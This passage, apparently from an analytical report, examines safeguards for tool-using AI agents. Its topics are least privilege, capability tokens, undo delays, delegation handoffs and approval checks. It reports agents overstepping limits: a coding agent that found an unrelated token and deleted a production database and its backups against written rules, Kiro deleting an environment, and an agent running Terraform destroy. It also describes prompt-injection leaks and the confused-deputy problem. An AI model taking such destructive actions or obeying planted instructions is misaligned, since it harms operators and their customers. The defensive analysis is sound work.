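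*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels, and the duplicate-accounts company could have used all of them. The search subagent would not have had the deletion tool. The deletion subagent could have called the tool only at the step that needed it, and only for account numbers on the list. The database would have returned names, addresses and dates of birth to the search subagent, but no payment details. At the fifth level, delegation, a subagent should get no more authority than its part of the task requires.

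None of these limits would have protected the 40 customers' accounts, because the task was to delete the accounts on the list. Least privilege limits damage outside the task but does little about mistakes within it. It would have helped only if someone had asked whether the task required deletion. A tool could instead have hidden the surplus accounts from staff and customers, which would have worked just as well without erasing anything.

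Leaving the choice of tool to the model works poorly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites tests with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes either a written instruction to prefer weaker tools and retry at the same privilege level before moving up, or extra training to use stronger tools only as a last resort. Both could make bad choices rarer, but the agent would still have permission to use the stronger tools when it doesn't need them.

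For this reason, most developers of such safeguards enforce the limits outside the model. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) lists several such systems, including Progent, which checks tool calls against written policies, and AgenTRIM, which narrows the tools the agent has at each step. Someone still has to write the policy or generate it from the user's request, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated request may cover more than the user intended. It also recommends judging these systems by the attacks they stop, the harmless actions they refuse and the delay they add. That seems right, because staff who keep hitting refusals will probably ask for a token with broader permissions.

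### The confused deputy

Even a program that has only the permissions it needs can use them for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write files in a system directory, where it was stored and kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, in the same directory. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

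Hardy asks who is to blame and finds that the code that wrote the output was correct when a programmer wrote it, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler its licence. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to express which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two. Some applications then turned out to need more than two, and the rules kept getting more complicated.

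Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that each identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for his debugging output. The user could not have had a capability for the billing file, so he could not have pointed the compiler at it.

Agents are easy to confuse in this way because instructions and data both reach them as text. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read files in a private repository and make their contents public. The agent had a right to read those files that the attacker lacked.

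*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies Hardy's analysis to agents by treating every tool an agent can see as authority it already holds. It proposes making a high-risk tool available only when the current step needs it and someone has authorised it. In the GitHub case, a token that worked only for the public repository would have stopped the leak. However, an agent with such a token is less flexible because it can't fetch useful information from other repositories.

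### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, was down for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the person running them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

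Amazon rejected this account and attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions and leading to no customer inquiries. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The newspaper reported a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool, and Amazon said the claim that it affected AWS was entirely false.

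The two accounts agree that an engineer had overly broad permissions and that an agent used them. They differ over which of these to call *the* cause, and as Thompson pointed out, that choice already involves a judgement about what we could expect of each party. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But an unnecessary permission is less dangerous when its holder has no reason to use it, and Kiro produced its own reason to delete the environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though its statement gives no figures.

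"User error" is a poor label even if every fact in Amazon's version is correct. The engineer may have used the role carelessly, but misconfigured access controls are a fault in how the company grants access. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports that managers were also encouraging use of the tool, had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use and were tracking adoption. And if Kiro asks for authorisation by default, then either someone approved the deletion or someone had turned the prompt off. Amazon did not specify which in its statement. We would need to know this to decide whether to examine what the prompt displayed or who may disable it.

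AWS afterwards introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access (access to the live systems that customers use). Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege, where a lock needs two keys held by different people. The Stack found that the announcement left out who counts as a peer and whether the rule covers an agent's access, and how much the rule helps depends on both. If a colleague reviews only the decision to give an engineer access, an agent that later inherits that access can still act alone. In March 2026, in a statement about separate outages in its retail business, Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The denial is consistent with a rule that covers production access whichever tool the engineer uses.

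### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. The agent searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but it worked for every command in Railway's programming interface (API), including volume deletion. The agent sent a single request, which deleted the production database and the volume's backups within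 nine seconds.

No person could have stepped in during those nine seconds. Crane told Aquino (*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, 2026) that he was at his computer and learned of the failure from text messages. But several people could have prevented the failure earlier. The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Link | What went wrong | Who could have stopped it, and how | Likely cost |
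|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Deleted storage to fix a login problem, against written rules | Cursor, by holding every destructive command until the user consents | More interruptions, and no protection if a command slips past the filter |
| Key | A token for web addresses could also delete data | PocketOS, by keeping it where the agent couldn't read it | Minutes |
| Key | The same | Railway, by offering tokens limited to one kind of action | Weeks of design work |
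| API | Deleted the volume at once | Railway, by applying the 48-hour delay it already had elsewhere | Days of work, and two days' extra storage per deleted volume |
| Backup design | The backups disappeared along with the volume | PocketOS, by keeping a recent copy with another provider | A monthly storage fee and regular tests |
| Company | The agent's test work and the production keys were on the same machine | PocketOS, by giving the agent a separate machine or account | A day or two of setup, and some convenience |

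When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in both environments, which makes the mistake easier to understand. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model composes such explanations afterwards, from the same record Crane could read. Crane's conclusion holds without it, because a rule in the agent's instructions is only advice and enforcement has to come from the token and the API.

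Railway and Crane disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane wrote that every token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that tokens for a single workspace or project already existed. He conceded that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. A project token limited to staging would have kept the agent out of production. But Crane needed his token to manage web addresses, presumably for live services, and the scopes Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a token works. They don't limit which commands it allows, except for applications that log in through a separate consent screen. So a narrower token that covered those live services might still have let the agent delete the production volume.

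The case against Railway is clearer for the API. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing an account, had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the API offered no such period. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, had used the same API command on the wrong volume and lost production data. A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The post doesn't mention an agent, and a person in a hurry can evidently make the same mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, that a system must check every access to every object, applies to safeguards like this one too, so the delay should cover deletions through both the dashboard and the API.

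PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the data after about two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway had kept off-site "disaster backups", and the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as apparently complete. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups.

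Computing notes that many readers blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work. Crane answers that he used the best model on sale and set it up as the vendors advise. That is a fair answer about the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't excuse three months without a usable copy of data that his customers needed every day. But Railway had the best opportunity to prevent the loss. It had already built the delay and knew from its own documentation that the API lacked it. A single change would protect all its customers, including those who make every other mistake in the table.

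### From hazards to enforceable rules

Narrow permissions don't prevent harm that comes from a combination of legitimate actions. In the GitHub case, there was good reason to let the agent both read private files and publish. Doshi and colleagues propose rules for such combinations, which they derive using STPA, the hazard analysis method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user adds a noon appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it overlaps with a work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues and mentions the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent and every tool worked, but the user had consented only to the new time.

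The losses here are a leak of the user's private information and a late notice to the other participants. They lead to two requirements. Emails about an event may include only its essential details, with nothing private unless the user authorises it. And whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly tell everyone else who is attending. A model can try to follow such sentences, but no software can verify that it has. Doshi and colleagues therefore restate them in terms of data and tool calls:

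- The details of an event are private to people who aren't attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient.
- Directly after each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply the rules in four tiers. It *blocks* private data from reaching the email tool. It *requires* an email to each attendee after a change. It *allows* the first such email without asking whether it is necessary. It asks the user to *confirm* ambiguous or high-stakes cases, such as deliberately including private data in an email.

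When the agent moves the meeting, it has to email Bob. Bob is attending, so the meeting's title and new time aren't private from him, but the medical appointment is. The program lets an email that gives only the new time go out without a prompt. If a draft mentions the treatment, the program stops it or asks the user, this time about the disclosure itself.

The program needs information about which data is private and which tools send data out. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools, but its annotations are few and optional. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to carry labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. Software could then block data labeled "private" from reaching any tool that writes externally, and prompt the user when a label is "unsure".

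The researchers checked the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants.

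The check covers only a simplified description of the system and sequences up to the chosen length. These limits are considerable, but within them the result is stronger than any number of trial runs with a real agent, because it holds regardless of what text the model produces. The researchers planned to build the program that would intercept real calls but had not yet done so.

The email's text is probably the hardest part in practice. After the agent has read the whole calendar, anything it writes could draw on the medical appointment. If the software treats all of the agent's text as private, it will block every email, including the ones the rules require. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as one conservative policy, blocking emails after the agent has listed events. This seems to have the same problem, because the agent must list events to find the clash. If the software instead estimates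 which events influenced the wording, the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes, which looks more promising because the agent can't leak an appointment that is missing from its record.

People still have to decide which losses are worth preventing and whether the labels are correct. No rule here checks whether 3 p.m. is a sensible time for Bob. Doshi and colleagues also restrict their proposal to agents with one narrow task, since nobody can state precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. The proposal therefore excludes agents like the one at PocketOS, which could send any request that a command shell can send. An intercepting program would have had to recognise the deletion of a volume inside a shell command.

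The duplicate accounts are a better fit. If the search subagent had attached "probable" to the data as a label instead of writing it in a report, the label would have stayed with the 40 account numbers when the orchestrator copied them, and the orchestrator could not have dropped it by accident. A rule could then have blocked "probable" matches from the deletion tool.

### When an undo period does more than a prompt

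After the deletion, Crane demanded a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself. Railway instead added a delay to its API, during which a deletion can be undone. For databases, the delay was probably the better choice. An approver has to recognise a mistake from the description of an action before it happens, whereas with a delay someone only has to notice in time that the database is missing, which is hard to overlook.

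*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a similar case from February 2026, in which an engineer let an agent run a destructive command it had announced. Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the existing ones in a "state file". He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform began building everything again and created some duplicates before he cancelled the run. He told the agent to remove the duplicates, then gave it an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, which added the production system to Terraform's list. It then announced that it would run Terraform's destroy command because this would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he didn't stop it, and he lost the database behind his course platform along with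 its automatic backups.

Nolan (2026) explains in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Claude Code can ask for permission before it acts, but some programmers prefer to let it run because this saves time. In this case, a confirmation prompt would have shown the coder the same command and the same plausible reason, so he would probably have agreed anyway.

A confirmation prompt and an undo period can be compared by the average share of the loss that each leaves. Let *m* be the share of dangerous actions that the approver lets through, *d* the chance that someone notices the harm in time to undo it, and *c* the share of the loss that remains after a successful undo. The prompt alone leaves *m*, and the undo period alone leaves (1 − *d*) + *dc*. Suppose people notice a deleted database in time in 9 cases out of 10, and a tenth of the loss remains because the service was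 down for a while. The undo period then leaves 0.1 + 0.09, or 19 percent of the loss, so a prompt does better only if the approver catches more than 81 percent of dangerous actions. These numbers are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

The result changes when nobody notices the harm quickly. A customer who shops once a year might not discover a deleted account for months, long after a 48-hour or even a 30-day undo period has ended. If *d* is 0.3 for the 40 doubtful accounts and *c* stays the same, the undo period leaves 73 percent of the loss. An approver who can see the doubtful pairs and catches half of them would do better. A company can use both safeguards, though approvers may read less carefully if they know they can reverse a mistake.

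The means of undoing a deletion must also be out of the agent's reach. PocketOS's backups appeared to have been deleted with the volume, and Grigorev's automatic backups were deleted with his database. In both cases the provider restored the data from a copy that the customer could not see and therefore could not delete. Amazon's support staff took 24 hours to restore Grigorev's data. He now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control, and every night a program restores the latest automatic backup and runs a query to check that it works. Least privilege therefore applies to recovery too, so an agent that may delete data should have no rights over the copies and should not be able to shorten the delay.

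Whether an action can be undone depends on the kind of action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into classes, from those that change nothing in the outside world to irreversible ones, for which no remedy exists or the cost is prohibitive. A company can classify actions before a task starts because the classes depend on the tools the agent has. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree and describes systems such as SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. Compensating actions don't always restore the earlier state. For example, a refund doesn't undo the inconvenience to a customer who spent a weekend without a rental car.

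*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, finds that rollback is the rarest capability it examines, and that undoing effects on the outside world is rarer still. One obstacle is that nobody can reverse the effects of bad information unless the system recorded which actions relied on it. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that copies a file or database before every destructive change, but says this may not work for emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions of that kind.

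Data that has left the company is the clearest case where an undo can't help. In the arithmetic above, *d* is zero, so even a poor approver is better than an undo period. A company can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so the sender can cancel, but the protection ends when the message leaves. Meta's staff could close the access their colleague had opened, but could not have made anyone forget a file they had already read. Similarly, after the calendar agent's email, the user can move the meeting back to noon, but Bob will still know about the appointment.

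## What is lost when one agent delegates to another

Narrow permissions and undo periods limit the damage a tool call can do, but they don't establish whether anyone wanted the call. When the deletion subagent wrote its command, it was working from 1,200 account numbers and an instruction to delete them. The first engineer had wanted something more careful, but most of that intent was lost as the task was delegated.

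### How a request thins out

She wanted each customer to have one account and nobody to lose their order history, but she typed only a request to remove the duplicate accounts, because a colleague would have understood the rest.

| Handoff | What the receiver got | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer to orchestrator | A request to remove duplicate accounts | Her purpose, and what she would count as a duplicate |
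| Orchestrator to search subagent | An instruction to find accounts that appear twice | The plan to delete whatever it found |
| Search subagent to orchestrator | 1,200 account numbers, 40 of them labelled "probable" | The matched pairs and their dates of birth |
| Orchestrator to deletion subagent | 1,200 account numbers to delete | The labels and the engineer's own words |

The second row is easy to overlook. The search subagent could not tell whether its list was for a mailing, where 40 doubtful matches would be acceptable, or for permanent deletion, where they would not. If it had known, it might have left the doubtful matches out.

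Some of this loss is deliberate. A subagent is useful partly because it works from a short record, and an orchestrator that passed everything down would gain little by splitting the task. So the company has to decide which facts a handoff must preserve. In this case, they were the purpose of the search and the doubt about the 40 matches.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management research, where it means the range of instructions that a person who accepts an authority will carry out without examining them. A model's training and standing instructions create a similar zone, in which the model complies with any request that doesn't clearly break a rule. When A delegates to B and B to C, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain because no agent questions it. Tomašev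 and colleagues want agents to challenge a request, or ask a person about it, when the request is permissible but ambiguous in context.

That would help most near the top of the chain. The deletion subagent's instruction was unambiguous because the orchestrator had already removed the labels that would have made it ambiguous. The orchestrator had seen those labels, so it was in a much better position to ask.

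### The two handoff checks in Claude Code

Losing the user's words also makes it harder for anyone else to check a subagent. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which an automated reviewer makes most of the approval decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message. Any task the orchestrator delegates therefore looks like something the user asked for.

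In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If an orchestrator had given that job to a subagent with the instruction "delete these remote branches", a reviewer watching only the subagent would have seen an explicit order and an action that matched it.

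Anthropic therefore runs the reviewer when work goes out, while the task is still recognisable as the orchestrator's choice. The reviewer can refuse the delegation. It works from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's own explanations or the output of its tools. (Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent nor text planted in a file can talk the reviewer into consenting.)

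In the duplicate accounts example, the reviewer would see the engineer's request and an instruction to delete 1,200 numbered accounts. It might well refuse, because Anthropic tells it not to treat a vague request to tidy up as consent to mass deletion. But it could not refuse because 40 of the matches were doubtful, since those labels were in the search subagent's report, which reached the orchestrator as tool output that the reviewer would not see. If the engineer had typed "permanently delete all duplicate accounts", the reviewer would probably have approved the whole list.

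A second check runs before the orchestrator gets the results, because prompt injection may have diverted a subagent whose task was harmless. The reviewer goes through everything the subagent did. If something looks wrong, the reviewer puts a security warning at the top of the results but doesn't withhold them.

A warning is weaker than a refusal, and it goes to the orchestrator, not to a person. It also comes after the subagent has acted, although the reviewer will have had a chance to block each of the riskier actions. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose to warn. A plausible reason is that if the results were discarded, a single false alarm could destroy hours of good work. After a warning, the orchestrator can still use the sound parts, and its own next steps also go through review.

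The return check examines actions, so it is poorly suited to catching a bad report. The search subagent only read customer records. Its history would look clean whether or not it had labelled the doubtful matches, and even if a planted sentence had changed its conclusions without changing its actions. Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for either handoff check. Neither check compares a subagent's report with the instructions the orchestrator writes from it, and the 40 customers lost their protection when the orchestrator wrote those instructions.

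### Intelligent AI Delegation

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as splitting up a task and also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, making roles and intent clear, and giving both sides a basis for trust. The paper proposes a framework with large markets in mind, where agents with different owners bid for work, but does not test it.

The "contract-first decomposition" rule proposed by Tomašev and colleagues would have helped with the duplicate accounts. Under this rule, an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, the agent must split the task further. "Find the duplicates" fails this test because nobody can quickly verify 1,200 judgements. The orchestrator would have to separate the pairs that agree on name, address and date of birth, which a simple program can confirm, from the 40 that need a person. The rule depends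 on the orchestrator recognising that a result is hard to verify, and Tomašev and colleagues note that models are prone to overconfidence.

The paper's answer to monitoring is less convincing for this case. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A often can't watch C, because the two have no agreement and B may not want to reveal its supplier. So B monitors C and sends A a signed summary, and A has to judge only whether B is good at monitoring. The paper's sample summary records that a sub-task is complete, with a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. The signature establishes who wrote the summary, but the summary is another handoff in which information can be lost. If the search subagent's report were compressed this way, it would become a score of about 0.97, and the 40 customers would be reflected only in the missing 0.03.

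Liability follows the same route, so an agent cannot avoid it by blaming its subcontractor. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B, and B claims from C.

### Can an agent take on liability?

Still, nobody can reasonably expect the user to audit a subagent four or five steps down a long chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", which are points fixed in advance where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, would need stricter firebreaks than reversible ones.

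The first option is difficult because an agent owns nothing. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, observe that agents have no natural legal personhood and no legal entity behind them to hold liable. They would tie each agent to a responsible human through a signed, time-limited delegation and have someone put up collateral before the agent acts. So when an agent "accepts liability", some person or company must have promised to pay for what it does.

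In the duplicate-accounts chain, one company runs all three agents. If its orchestrator accepted liability for the two subagents, the company would be insuring itself, and nothing would change for anyone else. The first option requires two separate organisations. Suppose the company had hired an outside data-cleaning service, whose agent ran both the search and the deletion. The service could promise to cover any loss its agent caused. It would then have a financial reason to check the agent, and the company would know where to send its claim.

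The promise is worth only as much as the money behind it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent's side should post a bond before starting work, and their sample bid pairs a price of about $5 with a 50-cent bond. The sample illustrates a data format and doesn't recommend a rate, but it shows the risk of setting a bond in proportion to the price. If repairing each of the 40 accounts cost $100, the loss would be $4,000, or 8,000 times the bond. The possible damage depends on what the agent can access, which may have little to do with the price of the job. A signed spending limit has the same weakness because it doesn't restrict what the agent can delete.

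In this example, the firebreak also protects the user, who is the engineer or her employer, rather than the 40 customers who lost their order histories. The customers gave no instructions to any agent and have no contract with the data-cleaning service, so a promise between the two companies gives them nothing directly. Money would not restore their order histories either. The first option is reasonable between solvent companies when money can repair the loss, but it works poorly for permanent deletion.

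The second option fits the example better because a request for fresh authority would go to the first engineer, the only person who knew what she had meant by "duplicate". The second engineer could only judge whether the deletion looked proper. The first engineer could restore in a few seconds what four handoffs had lost if the request read "40 of these pairs have different dates of birth; delete them too?", but not if it only read "Continue?". Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many such requests start approving them out of habit. They also warn against putting a person in the chain merely to absorb liability, citing Elish's moral crumple zones.

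### Authority that shrinks at each handoff

Firebreaks settle who pays or who decides. A company can also limit in advance how much authority each agent passes on, but many systems have no such limit. According to an O'Reilly article whose author is developing a token standard for delegation, each agent down the chain either reuses the original token and so gets too much authority, or has no token and leaves no trace. In the article's example, a finance assistant that is allowed to read customer transactions asks another agent to summarise them. The second agent then works on customer records although no policy gave it access.

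OAuth, the standard that many services use to give an application limited access to an account, solves part of this. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that an OAuth token can record a chain of parties acting for one another. But recording the chain doesn't reduce the authority passed on at each step, and no other part of the system does either.

Several recent designs do. The token in *SentinelAgent* (2026) contains these fields:

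- the sender and the receiver
- the actions it permits, and the policy rules that apply
- the intent, as text and as a list of numbers that a program can compare with other texts
- a hash of the parent token, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the original
- an expiry time and a signature

The first sender must be a human, and each receiver must be the next sender. *AGENTCAP* (2026) adds the rule that makes authority shrink, which is that a child token can only narrow its parent. If *S*ᵢ is the set of actions that token *i* permits and *t*ᵢ is its expiry time, a chain of three tokens must satisfy

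*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ and *t*₀ ≥ *t*₁ ≥ *t*₂.

To follow one token through three agents, suppose the deletion subagent starts an archiving subagent, which copies the order histories before anything disappears.

| Token | From and to | What it permits | Further delegation | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First engineer to orchestrator | Read, archive and delete customer accounts | Two more levels | 5 p.m. |
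| 1 | Orchestrator to deletion subagent | Read, archive and delete the 1,200 listed accounts | One more level | 2 p.m. |
| 2 | Deletion subagent to archiving subagent | Read and archive the 1,200 listed accounts | None | 1 p.m. |

When the archiving subagent asks for an order history, the database's access check starts with token 2 and works backward. It confirms that the deletion subagent signed the token, that the token permits no more than token 1 did, and that nobody has revoked it. It makes the equivalent checks on token 1, then checks token 0 against the key of the company's policy server, which issued it. *AGENTCAP* requires every link to be valid at the moment of the request, so an earlier successful check doesn't count.

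If a planted instruction leads the archiving subagent to attempt a deletion, the database rejects it because token 2 doesn't permit deletions. The subagent can't write itself a wider token, since the check rejects any child token with broader permissions than its parent. If the first engineer revokes token 0 at noon, both subagents lose their access at the next request. This partly solves the problem, raised in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis, that processes an agent has started may keep running after someone stops the agent.

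Like the other forms of least privilege, this would not have saved the 40 customers' accounts, because token 1 validly covers all 1,200. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can stop permissions from growing, but that a model may have chosen them in the first place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise finds that the unsolved problem is how to turn a task in ordinary language into limits that software can enforce, not the token's format. An OAuth permission such as "read files" doesn't specify why the files are being read or who may receive the result.

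A limit written by a person at the top would have prevented the 40 deletions. If token 0 had permitted deletion only where the date of birth also matched the account being kept, neither the orchestrator nor its subagents could have dropped that condition, and the database would have refused the requests. Shrinking tokens preserve a human's condition well once it exists, but the engineer still has to think of it.

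Narrowing has two other limits:

- **Shared allowances.** *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that two subagents can hold the same narrow right when only one may use it. If an orchestrator may delete at most 1,200 accounts and gives two subagents a token for 1,200 each, both tokens are valid and together they allow 2,400 deletions. Someone has to keep a common count.
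- **Deciding what is narrower.** *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that software can narrow a permission only if someone has defined which of two permissions is smaller, and this differs from field to field. Reading 1,200 records is clearly less than reading all of them. It is less clear whether hiding an account is a smaller power than editing it.

If agents can delegate only authority they already hold, the orchestrator must start with all the authority its subagents will need. This makes it the most powerful agent in the chain and the most rewarding one to attack. O'Reilly's article describes another arrangement, in which a payer asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make it. Only the banking agent can move money, and the others need only prove that they are entitled to ask. This seems preferable where one agent does all the dangerous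 work, but it exposes the banking agent to Hardy's confused deputy problem, so that agent has to verify each request carefully. Under this arrangement, the orchestrator handling the duplicate accounts could request deletions but not perform them.

The O'Reilly article acknowledges that none of these token designs is in mainstream use. Most companies will build their chains with whatever their framework already offers.

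### What the frameworks and protocols provide

LangChain's LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK are two widely used toolkits for building agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another, including agents from different companies. All four leave most of the responsibility for oversight to the developer, though the parts they leave differ.

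| | Pause for approval | Handoff | Original requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Wherever the developer puts one | A pause in a nested workflow also holds up the parent | A thread ID identifies the saved run, not a person |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | On tools the developer marks | Pauses still work after a handoff, but input checks cover only the first agent | The developer's application has to check who is calling |
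| MCP | Recommended, not required | Outside the protocol | The client acts for the owner of the data, if the developer uses authorisation at all |
| A2A | An agent can stop and send a request up the chain | The protocol's main purpose | No standard proof of whose authority an agent acts on |

In LangGraph, according to LangChain, the developer calls a function named *interrupt* where the run should stop. The program saves its state and waits indefinitely. To resume the run, the application supplies the thread ID and an answer, so the application must establish who is answering. The interrupted step then restarts from its beginning, and anything it did before the pause happens again. Circumstances may also have changed during the pause. If the second engineer approves Friday's list on Monday, a customer may have placed an order over the weekend through one of the "surplus" accounts. LangChain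 advises rereading such data before making the change. Where a separate system handles approvals, LangChain also advises checking that system for the decision and treating the resumed run only as a sign that the operator has come back.

The Agents SDK handles handoffs better. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, when a developer marks a tool as needing approval, the run pauses even if an agent further down the chain calls it. The automatic checks on inputs, however, run only for the first agent, so a check on the engineer's request would not cover the orchestrator's instruction to the deletion subagent, which is where the labels were missing. OpenAI tells developers to put validation next to the tool that has the effect. It also says that applications built with the SDK don't inherit the automated reviewer from Codex, its coding agent, so developers must add their own.

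The pause doesn't guarantee that a person looks at anything. OpenAI's sample code prints "Approval required" for each waiting call and approves it in the next line. That is fine for demonstrating the mechanism, but a developer who copies it will have a system that approves every waiting call without human review.

MCP is more explicit about the role of people but enforces less. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call but does not specify how. A tool can also pause to ask for more information. A protocol announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), adds that a server may do so only while handling a request, so every question traces back to something the user or their agent started. With several layers of agents, any of them may have started it, and the user may get a question about a subtask she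 did not know existed.

*Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it and forbids it to pass other tokens along, which prevents one kind of careless reuse. But permissions tend to grow rather than shrink during a task. When a call fails because the token is too narrow, the client should request a new one that covers both the permissions it requested before and those it now needs. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents this as useful for agents that work for a long time across many systems. It keeps them from losing access they still need, but an agent that needed the right to delete only once, in the morning, may still have it in the afternoon.

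An official MCP extension moves some of the duty from the developer to the company's administrators. According to the login-software vendor Descope, the company's identity system signs a statement of which client may use which server on behalf of which user, and users no longer see a consent screen. The server can still identify the user the client is acting for.

A2A comes closest to the second kind of firebreak. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's summary of version 1.0, an agent that receives a task can reject it, or stop partway and ask for authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the request travels up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. The specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY, an open-source project, has an interest in pointing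 out this gap because it offers identity software to fill it. According to DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026), agents also have no standard way to prove on whose authority they act.

In the duplicate accounts case, A2A could carry the deletion subagent's question back to the first engineer. Her company would still have to make sure that the question mentioned the 40 doubtful pairs, and that a "yes" covered only the accounts she had seen and only for that day.

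## What human approvers catch and miss

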